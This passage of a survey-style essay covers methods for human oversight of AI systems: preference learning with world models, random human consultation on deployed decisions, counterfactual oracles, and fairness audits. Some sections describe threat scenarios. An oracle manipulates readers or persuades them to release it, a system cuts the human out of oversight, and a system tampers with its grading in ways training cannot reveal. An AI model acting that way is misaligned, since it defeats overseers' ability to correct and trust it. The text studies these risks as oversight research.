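Later methods gave people different tasks. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), for example, asks them to compare pairs of simulated trajectories. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues reran ReQueST on the racing game with a real person and measured the person's waiting time. The search took 3 minutes and 14 seconds for each 50-step trajectory. The best result needed 75 trajectories, so the person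 waited four hours in addition to spending about 100 minutes labelling.

In their own method, the person uses the arrow keys to steer the car inside the environment model, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Ten 30-second drives replaced the four hours. With the same kind of labels, the agent scored higher than ReQueST's at every number of labels tested, although the difference between the best agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

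The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the reward model learns to prefer it with probability 1. If both are safe but one shows better driving, the target probability is 0.75, so safety counts for more. After 500 comparisons, the car left the road significantly less often than after comparisons without the safety question, but it tended to drive more slowly and score lower.

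A second person judged the same 600 pairs. Both people skipped 172 of them, partly because the environment model had hallucinated scenery. They disagreed on only 6 of the 293 pairs that both answered and that included at least one unsafe clip. This agreement matters because the method broke down when the researchers falsified more than about 15% of the answers to such pairs.

### Hazards missing from the environment model

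Suppose the long grass in the garden hides an uncovered well that appears in none of the recordings. The environment model predicts solid ground, so the person sees the robot reach its charger in the predicted trip and rates it 1. Both reward models learn that rating correctly, but when the robot makes the trip for real, it falls into the well. None of the four searches would have helped, because they all look for trajectories within the same environment model.

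Rare hazards can easily be absent from the recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues used 600 recordings for the basic racing game. If one trip in 1,000 includes a certain hazard, the chance that 600 independent recordings all lack it is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. Careful drivers make the problem worse because they avoid situations that the environment model needs to learn.

Rahtz and colleagues ran a partial test of this. They removed every trajectory that contained an accident, retrained the environment model and collected new ratings. The agent was about as safe as before, probably because the edge and the blocks were still visible in the remaining recordings and the contractor knew to give the lowest rating to anything too close to them. The environment model therefore doesn't have to show the accident as long as it shows a warning sign the person can recognise.

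Some accidents happen without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates the safe state from the broken cup. They suggest recording plastic cups being dropped and hoping that the environment model generalises. Kazantzidis and colleagues likewise recommend including past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers, though people can stage only the hazards they have thought of.

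Hazards can also mislead the reward model when they are present in the recordings. The racing agent drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They suspect that the reward model had learned to stay on grey and avoid green. Colour and surface always went together in the recordings, so a rule about colour fitted the labels as well as a rule about surface. The bank's data had the same problem with age and income. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest varying the colours in the recordings from the start.

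### Ratings that correct the environment model

Ratings can even reinforce an error in the environment model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe a maze in which one imagined route takes seven steps and another takes three because it passes through a wall. A person who rates success at the task may prefer the shorter route. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask which clip is more realistic and use the answer to retrain the environment model itself. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of the two clips under that model, training treats

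1 / (1 + e^(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

as the probability that the labeller finds clip 1 more realistic. If the model considers both routes equally likely, this is 0.5. An answer in favour of the seven-step route makes passing through the wall less probable relative to walking around it.

The method selects clips that start where several environment models disagree. With 1,600 labels, accuracy in predicting moves in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the clips started at random. However, these labels came from a program with access to the true maze, and an environment model built from scratch needed about a million labels to do roughly as well as one built from 1,000 real moves.

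People can easily see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but not that there should be a well under the grass, because solid ground looks realistic. Environment models trained on the same recordings may also all predict solid ground. In that case, the method would not select that spot for anyone to review.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) vary the environment itself. Their program samples several possible reward functions from its current probability distribution over them, works out what would follow if each were the true one, and generates routes through newly designed environments for people to rank. The formal version in *CRED* (2026) defines each environment by a set of parameters. An engineer could add a parameter for hidden wells, but would have to think of them first.

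### Agents that operate computers

Work with human raters is still mostly set in racing games and apple-collection arenas, though Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a laboratory robot as a possible next step. Environment models are now also used for language-model agents that operate computers. *R-WoM* (2025) gives the same reason for using them as ReQueST: trial and error isn't feasible because many actions are irreversible or hard to undo. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) simulates candidate actions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint by predicting a description of how the screen will change. A language model then chooses which action to carry out, so no person judges the imagined results.

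The benefit of such simulations is uncertain. *Computer-Using World Model* reports substantially more reliable decisions. However, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that forcing agents to simulate can lower their performance, and warns that agents may trust or misread the predicted futures. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found little gain when the agents also had tutorials. Its instructions for choosing an action allow a simulated result to count as feasible, rejected or unknown, but never as verified.

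Training data that lack failures are a problem here too. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning program will output without running it. An environment model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, where the agent needs it most, so the training data for *MLE-World* include failed episodes. Producing those failures takes little more than computing time. To record what happens when an agent deletes the wrong customer records, a company would need a copy of its system in which deletion does no harm. But people could then rate the agent's actual behaviour in that copy, without needing an environment model to predict it.

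## Consulting a human on a few decisions chosen at random

People can also judge what a system does in the real world, but they can seldom judge all of it. A system that trades assets may make millions of decisions, many of them within seconds. For such systems, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a *human in the counterfactual loop*. The system consults the human about a tiny, random share of its decisions and predicts the human's answers for the rest.

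Christiano's post on Arbital gives the example of a rule to buy any asset whose price will probably be higher tomorrow. The asset might be frozen, or the purchase might be illegal or unethical, and nobody can list all such exceptions in advance. A person who looked at the purchase might well notice the problem. So the system chooses purchases at random, each with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and for these it sends a person the relevant information and asks for a judgement, which may arrive long after the purchase. Whether or not it asks, the system predicts the judgement the person would give if asked and treats this prediction as the person's answer. The real answers train the predictor.

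In most of the other schemes, a person answers questions about hypothetical cases. Here the cases are real, but a person is consulted on only about one decision in 100,000. For the rest, human judgement steers the system through the answer a person would have given if asked. Even when a person is consulted, the answer comes too late to stop a bad purchase and can only improve later ones.

The scheme saves a lot of human time. Ten million decisions lead to about 100 consultations, which take 50 hours at half an hour each. Spending one minute on every decision would take about 80 years of full-time work. Since the system doesn't wait for the answer, a committee could replace the person. Christiano argues against lowering the probability to zero because people who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and because the predictor needs examples of their judgements.

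### Why the labelled cases resemble the rest

If engineers finish training a model before they deploy it, the cases it meets in use may differ from its training data. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that random consultation avoids this gap, because the labelled cases come from the decisions that the system makes in use. The argument has five steps:

1. Any decision may become a training case, and the random selection happens only after the system has decided.
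2. The system can't predict which decisions will be selected.
3. Its decisions therefore can't depend on the selection, and the labelled cases are a random sample of all its cases.
4. The system behaves well on the labelled cases.
5. It therefore behaves well on the unlabelled ones too.

If L is the loss on a decision, measured by what the person would say about it, steps 1 to 3 imply

E[L | labelled] = E[L | not labelled].

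Step 2 fails if, for example, a bank has an expert review only the loan applications that arrive on Mondays. A model that has the weekday as an input could match the expert on Mondays and follow any rule from Tuesday to Friday. With random selection, no feature separates the reviewed applications from the others. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but using one would make the selection unpredictable even to a very capable system.

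Step 4 is an assumption about the learning algorithm, and choosing decisions at random does not guarantee that it holds. Christiano assumes that training continues throughout deployment. Suppose the bank starts advertising to young professionals, so that younger applicants with high incomes become common. They become equally common among the labelled files, and a model that uses only age starts to receive corrections. The model keeps refusing these applicants until it has received enough corrections.

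If such applicants never occur, nobody labels one, and the age-only model can remain in use with a perfect record. Random consultation draws the labelled cases from the data distribution, whereas Sen and colleagues deliberately depart from it in their credit procedure. A model can therefore pass Christiano's test while relying on a spurious feature, as long as this does no harm in the cases that arise.

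### What a hundred consultations can show

The equation above concerns averages. If the person approves of the system's decision in all 100 consultations, one can be 95% confident that the system goes wrong in at most about 3% of its decisions. That still allows up to about 300,000 bad decisions out of ten million.

Rare failures are much harder to find. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions happens about 100 times in ten million. A person is consulted on each decision with a chance of 0.001%, so the chance that a person labels at least one of these failures is about 100 × 0.001%, or 0.1%. The table shows this chance for other failures and for a second consultation rate.

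| Frequency of the failure | Failures in ten million decisions | Chance of at least one label at 0.001% | Chance of at least one label at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 10% |

Consulting on 1% of decisions would mean 100,000 consultations, or 50,000 hours of work at the same half-hour each.

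An average can also hide a rare failure that matters more than everything else. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions and costs £10 million each time adds £100 to the average cost of a decision. The equation still holds, because the expected cost of a labelled decision also includes that £100. But in 999 runs out of 1,000, the failure doesn't appear in the labels collected.

Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* makes the same point in terms of learning. Theorists can sometimes prove that a learner will make only a limited number of mistakes, but a learner can learn only from mistakes it gets feedback on. If people review 1% of decisions, each mistake counted in such a proof means about 100 bad decisions, of which only the last is corrected. If they review 0.001%, it means about 100,000. At that review rate, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would first be corrected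 after ten billion decisions on average.

Christiano also gives an example in which random checks miss an error that affects every answer. Someone asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range and see whether the three answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and repeat the process until one number is left, which they check by hand. If the system wrongly treats 1 as prime, its answer for the whole range is wrong, but all its answers are consistent. The check exposes the error only if the random choices lead to 1, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts.

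*Low stakes alignment* calls a situation *low-stakes* if all that matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain the system. Recommending films is probably low-stakes, since a few poor recommendations do little harm and the system can learn from them. In high-stakes settings, random consultation has to be combined with another method.

### Choosing the riskier cases

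An obvious improvement is to consult people more often where a failure seems likely. Suppose a program gives each decision a risk score and flags 1,000 of the ten million, including 60 of the 100 failures. The company spends half of its 100 consultations on flagged decisions and half on the others. Each flagged decision then has a 5% chance of review, and the chance that a person labels at least one of the 60 flagged failures is about 95%. The chance that a person labels at least one of the 40 unflagged failures falls from 0.04% to 0.02%.

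This weakens the original argument, because the labelled cases are no longer a random sample and the share of failures among them is a poor estimate of the overall share. The company can correct for this by weighting each label by one divided by the decision's chance of selection, much as importance sampling reweights patients. A label on a flagged decision then counts for 20 decisions, and a label on any other decision counts for about 200,000. If the company reviewed only flagged decisions, no weighting could help, because the labels would contain no information about the rest.

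Risk-based selection also weakens step 2. A system with access to the score, or to the features used to compute it, can detect that a flagged decision is about 10,000 times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one. Good behaviour on flagged decisions then doesn't imply good behaviour on unflagged ones. The 50 consultations chosen at random from the unflagged decisions still support the argument for those decisions, but with half the original sample.

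Someone also has to build the risk score. *Active learning for opaque predictors* asks whether the predictor's own output could identify the most informative cases, and leaves the question open. The paper focuses on errors that a system repeats in situations people rarely or never check, and treats these as more fundamental than a few catastrophic errors. If the predictor is undecided between two hypotheses that disagree in only a few situations, a label on one of those situations rules out one hypothesis. Looking for predictions close to 50% could help find such cases, but would miss confident wrong predictions.

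### Learning from fewer labels

Christiano's other reply is that a capable predictor needs few labels, because it can learn about people's judgements from other sources. A system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out, without labelled examples of falling boxes, that this person would object to dropping them. In the same way, the system could foresee an objection to a rare kind of failure that no consultation has covered.

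This would reduce the number of failures, but it wouldn't make them easier to detect. If the predictor is wrong about a situation that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, the chance that a consultation reveals the error is the same as before. General knowledge also helps more with some judgements than with others. Like the vision-language model that Koebler and colleagues tried on knee X-rays, a predictor may foresee everyday objections and miss those that only an expert would raise.

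### Constructed test cases

If a dangerous situation rarely occurs, people can construct and label it in advance, which makes it a counterfactual input in the ordinary sense. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* proposes that one model, the *synthesizer*, construct cases that resemble those the system will meet later. Another model, the *distinguisher*, tries to tell the constructed cases from real ones. The synthesizer gets a higher reward the more convincing its cases are, and the system trains on them together with human judgements.

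The training cases have to be convincing because a system that can tell them from real cases may treat the real ones differently. For example, if all training data come from before 30 November, a system that sees that date on a calendar can infer that the case is real. Christiano suggests using another program, the *censor*, to hide such details, though it may have to hide so much that the case becomes useless. He calls the whole scheme "not very good" but takes it as a sign that the problem has no fundamental obstacle.

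The synthesizer can also receive a reward for realistic cases that the system handles badly. Some cases are too hard for any current system, so Christiano would look for those on which further training helps. He would also prioritize cases by their probability multiplied by their importance, so a rare case would deserve attention if a mistake on it would be serious enough.

In 2016, Christiano extended the idea to events that must never happen, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In *Learning with catastrophes*, a quality analyst judges transcripts of what the system observed and did. Some transcripts come from invented situations, so training can start before the system has acted, as it can when people rate imagined behaviour. The analyst marks a transcript as catastrophic only if the situation was plausible and the decision was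 catastrophically bad.

With unlimited labels and computing time, a program could run the system in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to the training data, and repeat the search until none remain. Christiano argues that this process must end if the learning algorithm is competent. But the search takes exponentially long, so he replaces it with an adversary, a program that tries to construct an environment in which the system causes a catastrophe. If the adversary fails a set number of times in a row, the system is allowed to act in the real world. The adversary can still miss a situation that later occurs in reality, and Christiano doesn't think the method can work on its own.

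*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a tool that helped people find failures in a system meant to generate text without injuries. The examples they found can't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, because people chose them for being difficult. Random consultation complements this method because it can estimate that rate for common failures.

### Answers that nobody reads

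Predictions can also influence the events they are about. If many investors trust a program that predicts a company's profits, a high prediction may attract money and customers and so raise the profits. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a very capable *oracle*, meaning a system that only answers questions, could earn a higher reward by manipulating its readers, or even by persuading them to release it from confinement.

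Their *counterfactual oracle* receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the system shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, a random event E, called an *erasure*, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program waits for the true value F and compares it with the answer o. If it scores answers by squared error, the reward is

R = I_E × (−(F − o)²),

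where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since nobody reads the answer after an erasure, the answer can't change F, and so

E[F | E, o] = E[F | E].

The expected score after an erasure is therefore −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)². The oracle can't affect the variance, so its best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the prediction. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is 0 whenever anyone reads the prediction.

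Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the counterfactual oracle should answer 6. When people read that answer, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. In the experiment, the error fell to zero when the answers were erased but not when people read them.

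An oracle scored on its published answers could do better by answering 10.5. The profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, which matches the prediction only because the prediction was published. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 6 is more useful to someone who wants to know about the company itself, as long as they remember that it assumes nobody saw the answer.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that this is essentially Christiano's idea, with an erasure corresponding to the selection of a case for training. Dai adds that in both schemes the system's output must not influence the label. In the trading example, the system might raise an asset's price by buying it, and a person judging the purchase a week later may approve of it because the price went up. To prevent this, the person should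 see only the information available before the purchase, excluding the system's prediction.

The oracle's questions also need answers that a program can score. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. Christiano's scheme can handle less definite questions, because a person supplies the label.

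Using several oracles can undo the protection. One commenter on Dai's post imagines two groups that each run a counterfactual oracle with its own random erasures. When one oracle's answer is erased, people usually still read the other's. If the published answer affects profits as in the experiment, each oracle learns to answer 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the other's answer, and both settle at 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction. The groups could avoid this by using the same random number, so that both answers are erased together.

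Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle in a different way. The system works out the best action in a world model designed to differ from the real world, then performs that action in reality. For an oracle, the model could describe a world in which nobody reads the answer.

### Christiano's reservations

Christiano acknowledges that the predictor can be wrong. If it understands people very well, any failure is either a rare prediction error or something that a human overseer would also have allowed. With a weaker predictor, the system may make mistakes that a person would have caught if actually consulted. Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and then testing whether the system predicts their conclusions better than a person who has to decide quickly. If it does,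 there is less reason to ask a person each time.

Correctly predicting a person's judgment may not be enough either. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Christiano's project, a second problem besides wrong predictions is that some decisions are too complex for people to judge without help. *Learning with catastrophes* similarly argues that a powerful system's actions might look harmless to a human judge and still be catastrophic. The system would then correctly predict the person's approval and go ahead.

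His other main reservation is that the system might have a reason to cut the person out. Every form of oversight depends on the system's cooperation, and a flexible autonomous system would have many opportunities to withhold it. Predicting the person's answers adds another component that can fail, though Christiano considers this a minor addition to the many others. But he also thinks that because consultation takes little human time, people can oversee plans in detail, including any actions that would remove them from the process.

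Random consultation does little to deter a single action of that kind, since the chance of a review is one in 100,000 and the review may come after the action. The labels may not reveal the danger beforehand either. The discussion under Dai's post compares a system that tries to match the person's label with one that tries to get a good recorded score, by tampering with the grading if necessary. The two behave identically in every training case without tampering, so they receive the same scores there.

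## Causes that no expert has listed

A human overseer can only correct faults that show up in the decisions they review. Labels on altered inputs can also correct faults that haven't shown up yet, but only if a person or a program first alters the part of the input that causes the fault. An auditor who works through a list of suspect features can miss the one the model relies on, even if every label is correct.

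### A proxy for the suspect feature

Suppose the bank's files also record a postcode, either coastal or urban. In the training data, everyone on the coast is older and has a high income, and everyone in the city is younger and has a low income. The model approves everyone on the coast and refuses everyone else. The auditor worries about age discrimination and picks age to vary, so the program gives each of 200 files a random age and leaves the postcode and income unchanged.

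The model's output never changes, so the influence of age (how often the output changes when the program redraws age alone) is 0. The labeller judges by income and approves every file with a high income. All of those files still have a coastal postcode, so the model agrees with the labeller on all 200. The labels are correct, but they give the learning algorithm no errors to correct.

The same thing happens in messier data. Redrawing age doesn't change how the other features relate to each other, so if neither the model nor the labeller uses age, they disagree exactly as often on the altered files as on the real ones.

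A model that starts out using age could switch to the postcode. The 200 labels contradict the age-only model on about 100 files, but they fit a postcode-only model and an income-only model equally well. Whichever of the two the model switches to, the influence of age falls from 0.5 to 0, and an auditor who checks only that number will think the correction has worked. An auditor who shared Sen and colleagues' concern about postcodes would check the postcode's influence, find that it was 0.5, and have the program redraw the postcode as well, but nobody will do this for a proxy they don't know about.

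### Copies that outvote one another

Suppose the number of years as a customer is a third proxy, and a model approves an applicant if at least two of the three features (age, postcode and years as a customer) point to an older person. In the training data, the three always agree. If the program redraws one of them, the other two still form a majority and the decision stays the same, so each feature has an influence of 0 even though the three together determine the decision.

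The table shows how often four models disagree with a labeller who judges by income. In the last column, the program takes all three values from one other applicant.

| Model uses | Real files | Age redrawn | Postcode redrawn | All three replaced together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Age | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Postcode | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Majority of the three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

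An auditor might notice something odd about the majority model, because income also has an influence of 0, yet the model approves half the applicants. Nothing would look odd if a few other features in the model had influence.

Computing an influence requires no labels, so a program could also test groups of features. Twenty features form 1,140 groups of three, and a hundred features form 161,700. A computer can test that many, but someone still has to decide which influential groups are objectionable.

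The expert could instead say what the decision may depend on, such as income, and have the program replace everything else with another applicant's entries. This would expose the age, postcode and majority models all at once. An incomplete edit with a reversed label might teach the model to ignore debts, but this method wouldn't, because the labeller judges each file with the debts it now contains. However, the expert would have to list every entry that belongs with income, such as tax records and job title, or the program would produce files with contradictory entries.

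### Pathways that double with every variable

Some experts have to judge both whether and how a feature may affect a decision. Suppose n variables lie in a fixed order between a cause and an outcome. The cause affects all of them, each one affects all the later ones, and all of them affect the outcome. Each subset of the variables, including the empty one, gives exactly one causal pathway, so there are 2ⁿ pathways.

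Two variables give four pathways, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. An expert who spent one minute on each pathway would need 17 hours for ten variables and more than eight years of full-time work for twenty.

Judgements like these are part of *path-specific fairness*. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), one advantage of causal definitions is that practitioners have to say which pathways they accept, which makes their value judgements explicit. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair pathways only.

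Chiappa and Gillam's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 45.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants got in. The difference arose because women applied more often to departments that admitted few people. Chiappa and Gillam do not consider it unfair for sex to affect admission through the choice of department, so a fair system may leave that effect in place.

Their method doesn't always require an expert to judge every pathway. In their linear example, the later steps of a pathway are unfair only because they pass on the effect of an unfair first step. With ten intermediate variables, an expert who reasons this way has to judge only the 11 arrows that leave the sensitive attribute. But the first step doesn't always determine whether a pathway is fair. A lender might accept that a career break reduced an applicant's savings but object to a penalty for the break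 itself, even though both pathways begin with the same arrow from sex to career break.

### Two diagrams that fit the same records

An expert's verdict on a pathway depends on the causal diagram. Suppose a lender's score depends on sex, job grade and weekly hours. On average, women are one grade lower than men. Each grade adds two hours of work a week, and women work three hours less than men in the same grade. The score rises by 4 points per grade and 1 point per hour, and being a woman directly lowers it by 5 points. The expert objects to the direct effect, and also to every pathway that goes from sex to grade first, because promotion may involve discrimination. The expert accepts pathways that go from sex to hours first, believing that people choose their hours.

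The effect along a pathway is the product of the effects along its arrows. For example, the pathway from sex to grade to hours to score has an effect of −1 × 2 × 1 = −2 points. The expert's objections apply to 11 of the 14 points that women lose. Chiappa and Gillam's method would raise the grade in each woman's file by one and the hours by two, and remove the direct penalty. Her score would rise by 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 points, and whatever else distinguished her from other women would still count.

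Now suppose the diagram has one arrow backwards, and long hours lead to promotion. Suppose also that grades have a variance of 1 among people of the same sex, hours have a variance of 4 among people of the same sex and grade, and both follow bell curves. A second diagram with that arrow reversed then fits the records exactly as well as the first.

| Pathway from sex to score | Grade affects hours | Hours affect grade |
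|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | −5 |
| Through grade only | −4 | +1 |
| Through hours only | −3 | −5 |
| Through both | −2 | −5 |
| All pathways | −14 | −14 |
| Unfair part, by the expert's rule | −11 | −4 |

The expert would add 11 points to a woman's score under one diagram and 4 under the other, even with the same records and the same view of fairness, and collecting more records can't show which diagram is right.

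*Counterfactual Fairness* mentions requiring approximate fairness under all the competing diagrams at once as one response to this problem. A correction of 7.5 points would be off by 3.5 under either diagram, but might be further off under a third that nobody had drawn. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) works through examples of existing methods producing biased predictions because their causal model is wrong. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) warns that even slight errors in the model can considerably change conclusions about fairness.

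If an unrecorded factor such as health affects both job grade and repayment, the records may not be enough to determine the effect along a pathway, even if the expert knows that the factor exists. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that gives upper and lower bounds on the effect in such cases.

Chiappa and Gillam address a different mismatch, in which the arrows are right but the equations are too simple. The part of the data that the equations can't explain then still depends on sex, so the correction leaves some unfairness. They add hidden variables and penalise any difference between men and women in how those variables are distributed.

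The researchers tested the method by adding discrimination against women to the Berkeley data. A model that used the discrimination was 71.6% accurate, compared with 67.9% for one that used only the department and 67.1% for theirs. Their model had therefore removed roughly the right amount, but the researchers had created the unfair pathway themselves and knew where it was. On census data, for which they assumed a causal diagram, the penalty almost eliminated the difference in the hidden variable for marital status. Accuracy after correction fell from 81.7% to 79.4%, and then to 74.0% with further training, which is no better than a dummy classifier. The researchers can't tell from the penalty whether an arrow in the diagram points the wrong way.

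### Asking annotators what else might matter

An expert can look at individual cases and suggest what might explain them, without drawing up a complete list or diagram of causes. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. The model may fail at a clinic for current and former smokers, because smokers are often thin but still at high risk. If the records don't mention smoking, nobody can add it to the model directly. But someone who sees an underweight patient with heart disease may suggest that the patient smokes.

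Annotators look at each training case together with its label and write down additional reasons for the label. Write x for the recorded features and c for the unrecorded variable that these answers stand for. Training then minimises

max over Q of E_Q[ E[ℓ | x, c] ],

where ℓ is the model's loss and Q is any subgroup defined by x and c that makes up at least a share α of the cases. In words, the model has to do well even if the future population consists entirely of the worst such subgroup. Without the restriction to x and c, the worst subgroup would simply be all the cases that the model gets wrong. Annotators rarely use identical words, so a program converts their answers into vectors and treats cases with similar answers as neighbours. The finished model uses only x and requires no annotations for new cases.

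In a simulated diagnosis task, a model can predict pregnancy from what patients report or from a noisy clinical measurement. In one version, 5% of patients in the training data lie, compared with 80% of the adolescents in the test data. A model that relies only on the reports is right 95% of the time in training and 20% in testing, whereas the measurement alone gives the right answer about 69% of the time in both. With ordinary training, the model relied mainly on the reports. With training for the worst case, it relied more on the measurement. Worst-case training had this effect only if the simulated annotations took the label into account, because a false report can't be recognised without knowing whether the patient is pregnant.

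In an experiment with crowd workers, the researchers rotated about 10% of 4,000 images of handwritten digits and covered part of each image in another 10%. Every digit in the test data was upside down. The workers saw each training image with its label and described what had happened to the image.

| Training | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% |
| Worst case, without annotations | 41–43% |
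| Worst case, annotations shuffled between images | 42% |
| Worst case, crowd workers' annotations | 48% |
| Worst case, true transformations | 52% |

The shuffled annotations show that the gain came from what the workers wrote. The workers didn't know which transformations to expect, but they knew what kind of cause to look for because they were asked what transformation they thought had happened. They often didn't notice when an 8 was upside down, but this did little harm because an upside-down 8 looks much the same.

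The second test used police stops in New York. The model had to predict whether a stop led to an arrest, and the unrecorded variable was the location. In the training data, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. For each stop, annotators explained why they thought the police had stopped the person and had or hadn't made an arrest. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, which was nearly half the gain from using the true locations.

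Annotators mentioned drug dealing or racism rather than Brooklyn, but Srivastava and colleagues found that these answers helped predict the location. The recorded features alone predicted it with 61.3% accuracy, and adding the annotations raised this to 64.8%. Adding the arrest label instead raised it to 65.9%. The annotators had seen the label and often repeated it, so their annotations may have carried little information about location beyond the label.

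A theorem in the paper explains why annotators don't have to name the right variable. Let R* be the lowest worst-case loss that any model could achieve if the true variable were known. A model trained on annotations exceeds it by at most

R*(K_f K_g − 1) + (LM/α)(A_f K_g + A_g).

The K terms measure how much translating between the true variable and the annotations stretches the distances between cases, and the A terms measure how inaccurate the translation is. L limits how abruptly the loss can change between neighbouring cases, and M is the largest possible loss. If annotators describe every smoker as having "bad lungs", the translation works well and the model is protected. If nothing they write varies with smoking, A_g is large and the theorem guarantees little. Annotation errors also matter more for small subgroups, counting four times as much when the smallest subgroup is 5% of the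 population as when it is 20%.

Combinations of causes are harder to describe than single causes. If smoking is dangerous only together with a certain drug, an annotator may mention smoking for one patient and the drug for another. The training procedure can then protect smokers and people who take the drug, but it has no information about who does both.

### Changes proposed by the model's own rule

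A program can also look for what the model itself relies on. The image method does this by searching for changes that flip the model's answer. In the bank example, such a search could change an applicant's postcode from one on the coast to one in the city. A labeller who judges by income would reject the new decision, even without knowing that the postcode stands in for age.

For text, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) starts from a logistic regression and considers only words with large weights. In a set of book reviews, "free" had a strongly negative weight because dull books were often free. To separate such words from ones like "boring", the program removes the word from a sentence and searches for a *closest opposite match*, a sentence with the opposite label that is nearly the same once its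 own heavily weighted word is removed. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977, above the threshold of 0.95. The program then replaces the words that pass this test with their antonyms, reverses the label and adds the new text to the training data.

This raised accuracy on reviews that people had revised by 12 to 25 percentage points. Most of the words the program selected were relevant to the label, but it missed many others that were. When people supplied the words instead, a list of about 50 was as useful for training as 1,700 reviews rewritten by hand. A short list from a person can therefore save a lot of editing, at least for film reviews, where most people can name the words that matter.

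The match doesn't prove that a word is a cause. If reviewers praise one director's films and dislike another's, "a Spielberg film" could closely match a phrase with the other director's name. The antonym dictionary would probably prevent a swap of the two names, since names have no antonyms, but a more flexible generator might swap them and reverse the label.

Selecting features by large weights can also miss features that occur together. Wang and Culotta consider only words with weights above 1 or below −1. If three words always occur together, a regression with the usual penalty on large weights divides their joint weight equally. A joint weight of 2.4 becomes 0.8 for each word, so all three fall below the threshold.

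A generator that changes several features at once could find causes that no expert has listed, especially if it has learned that those features go together. But in the bank example, the training data also link income to age, postcode and years as a customer. A generator that makes only realistic files may therefore change all four, and the labeller will agree with the model's new answer.

Even a perfect generator can't help if the expert misjudges the cause. A scan might contain an early sign of disease that the model has learned but doctors haven't yet discovered. If the generator removes the sign and the model changes its diagnosis, a radiologist who sees no relevant change will keep the old label. Training will then teach the model to ignore a real cause. The radiologist would answer the image method's yes/no question the same way if the generator had removed a hospital tag, so the answer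 can't distinguish the two cases.

### Agents that edit prompts

Large language models have no fixed list of input features, and people can't read every conversation to look for suspicious ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, use other language models to do this work. Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
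2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

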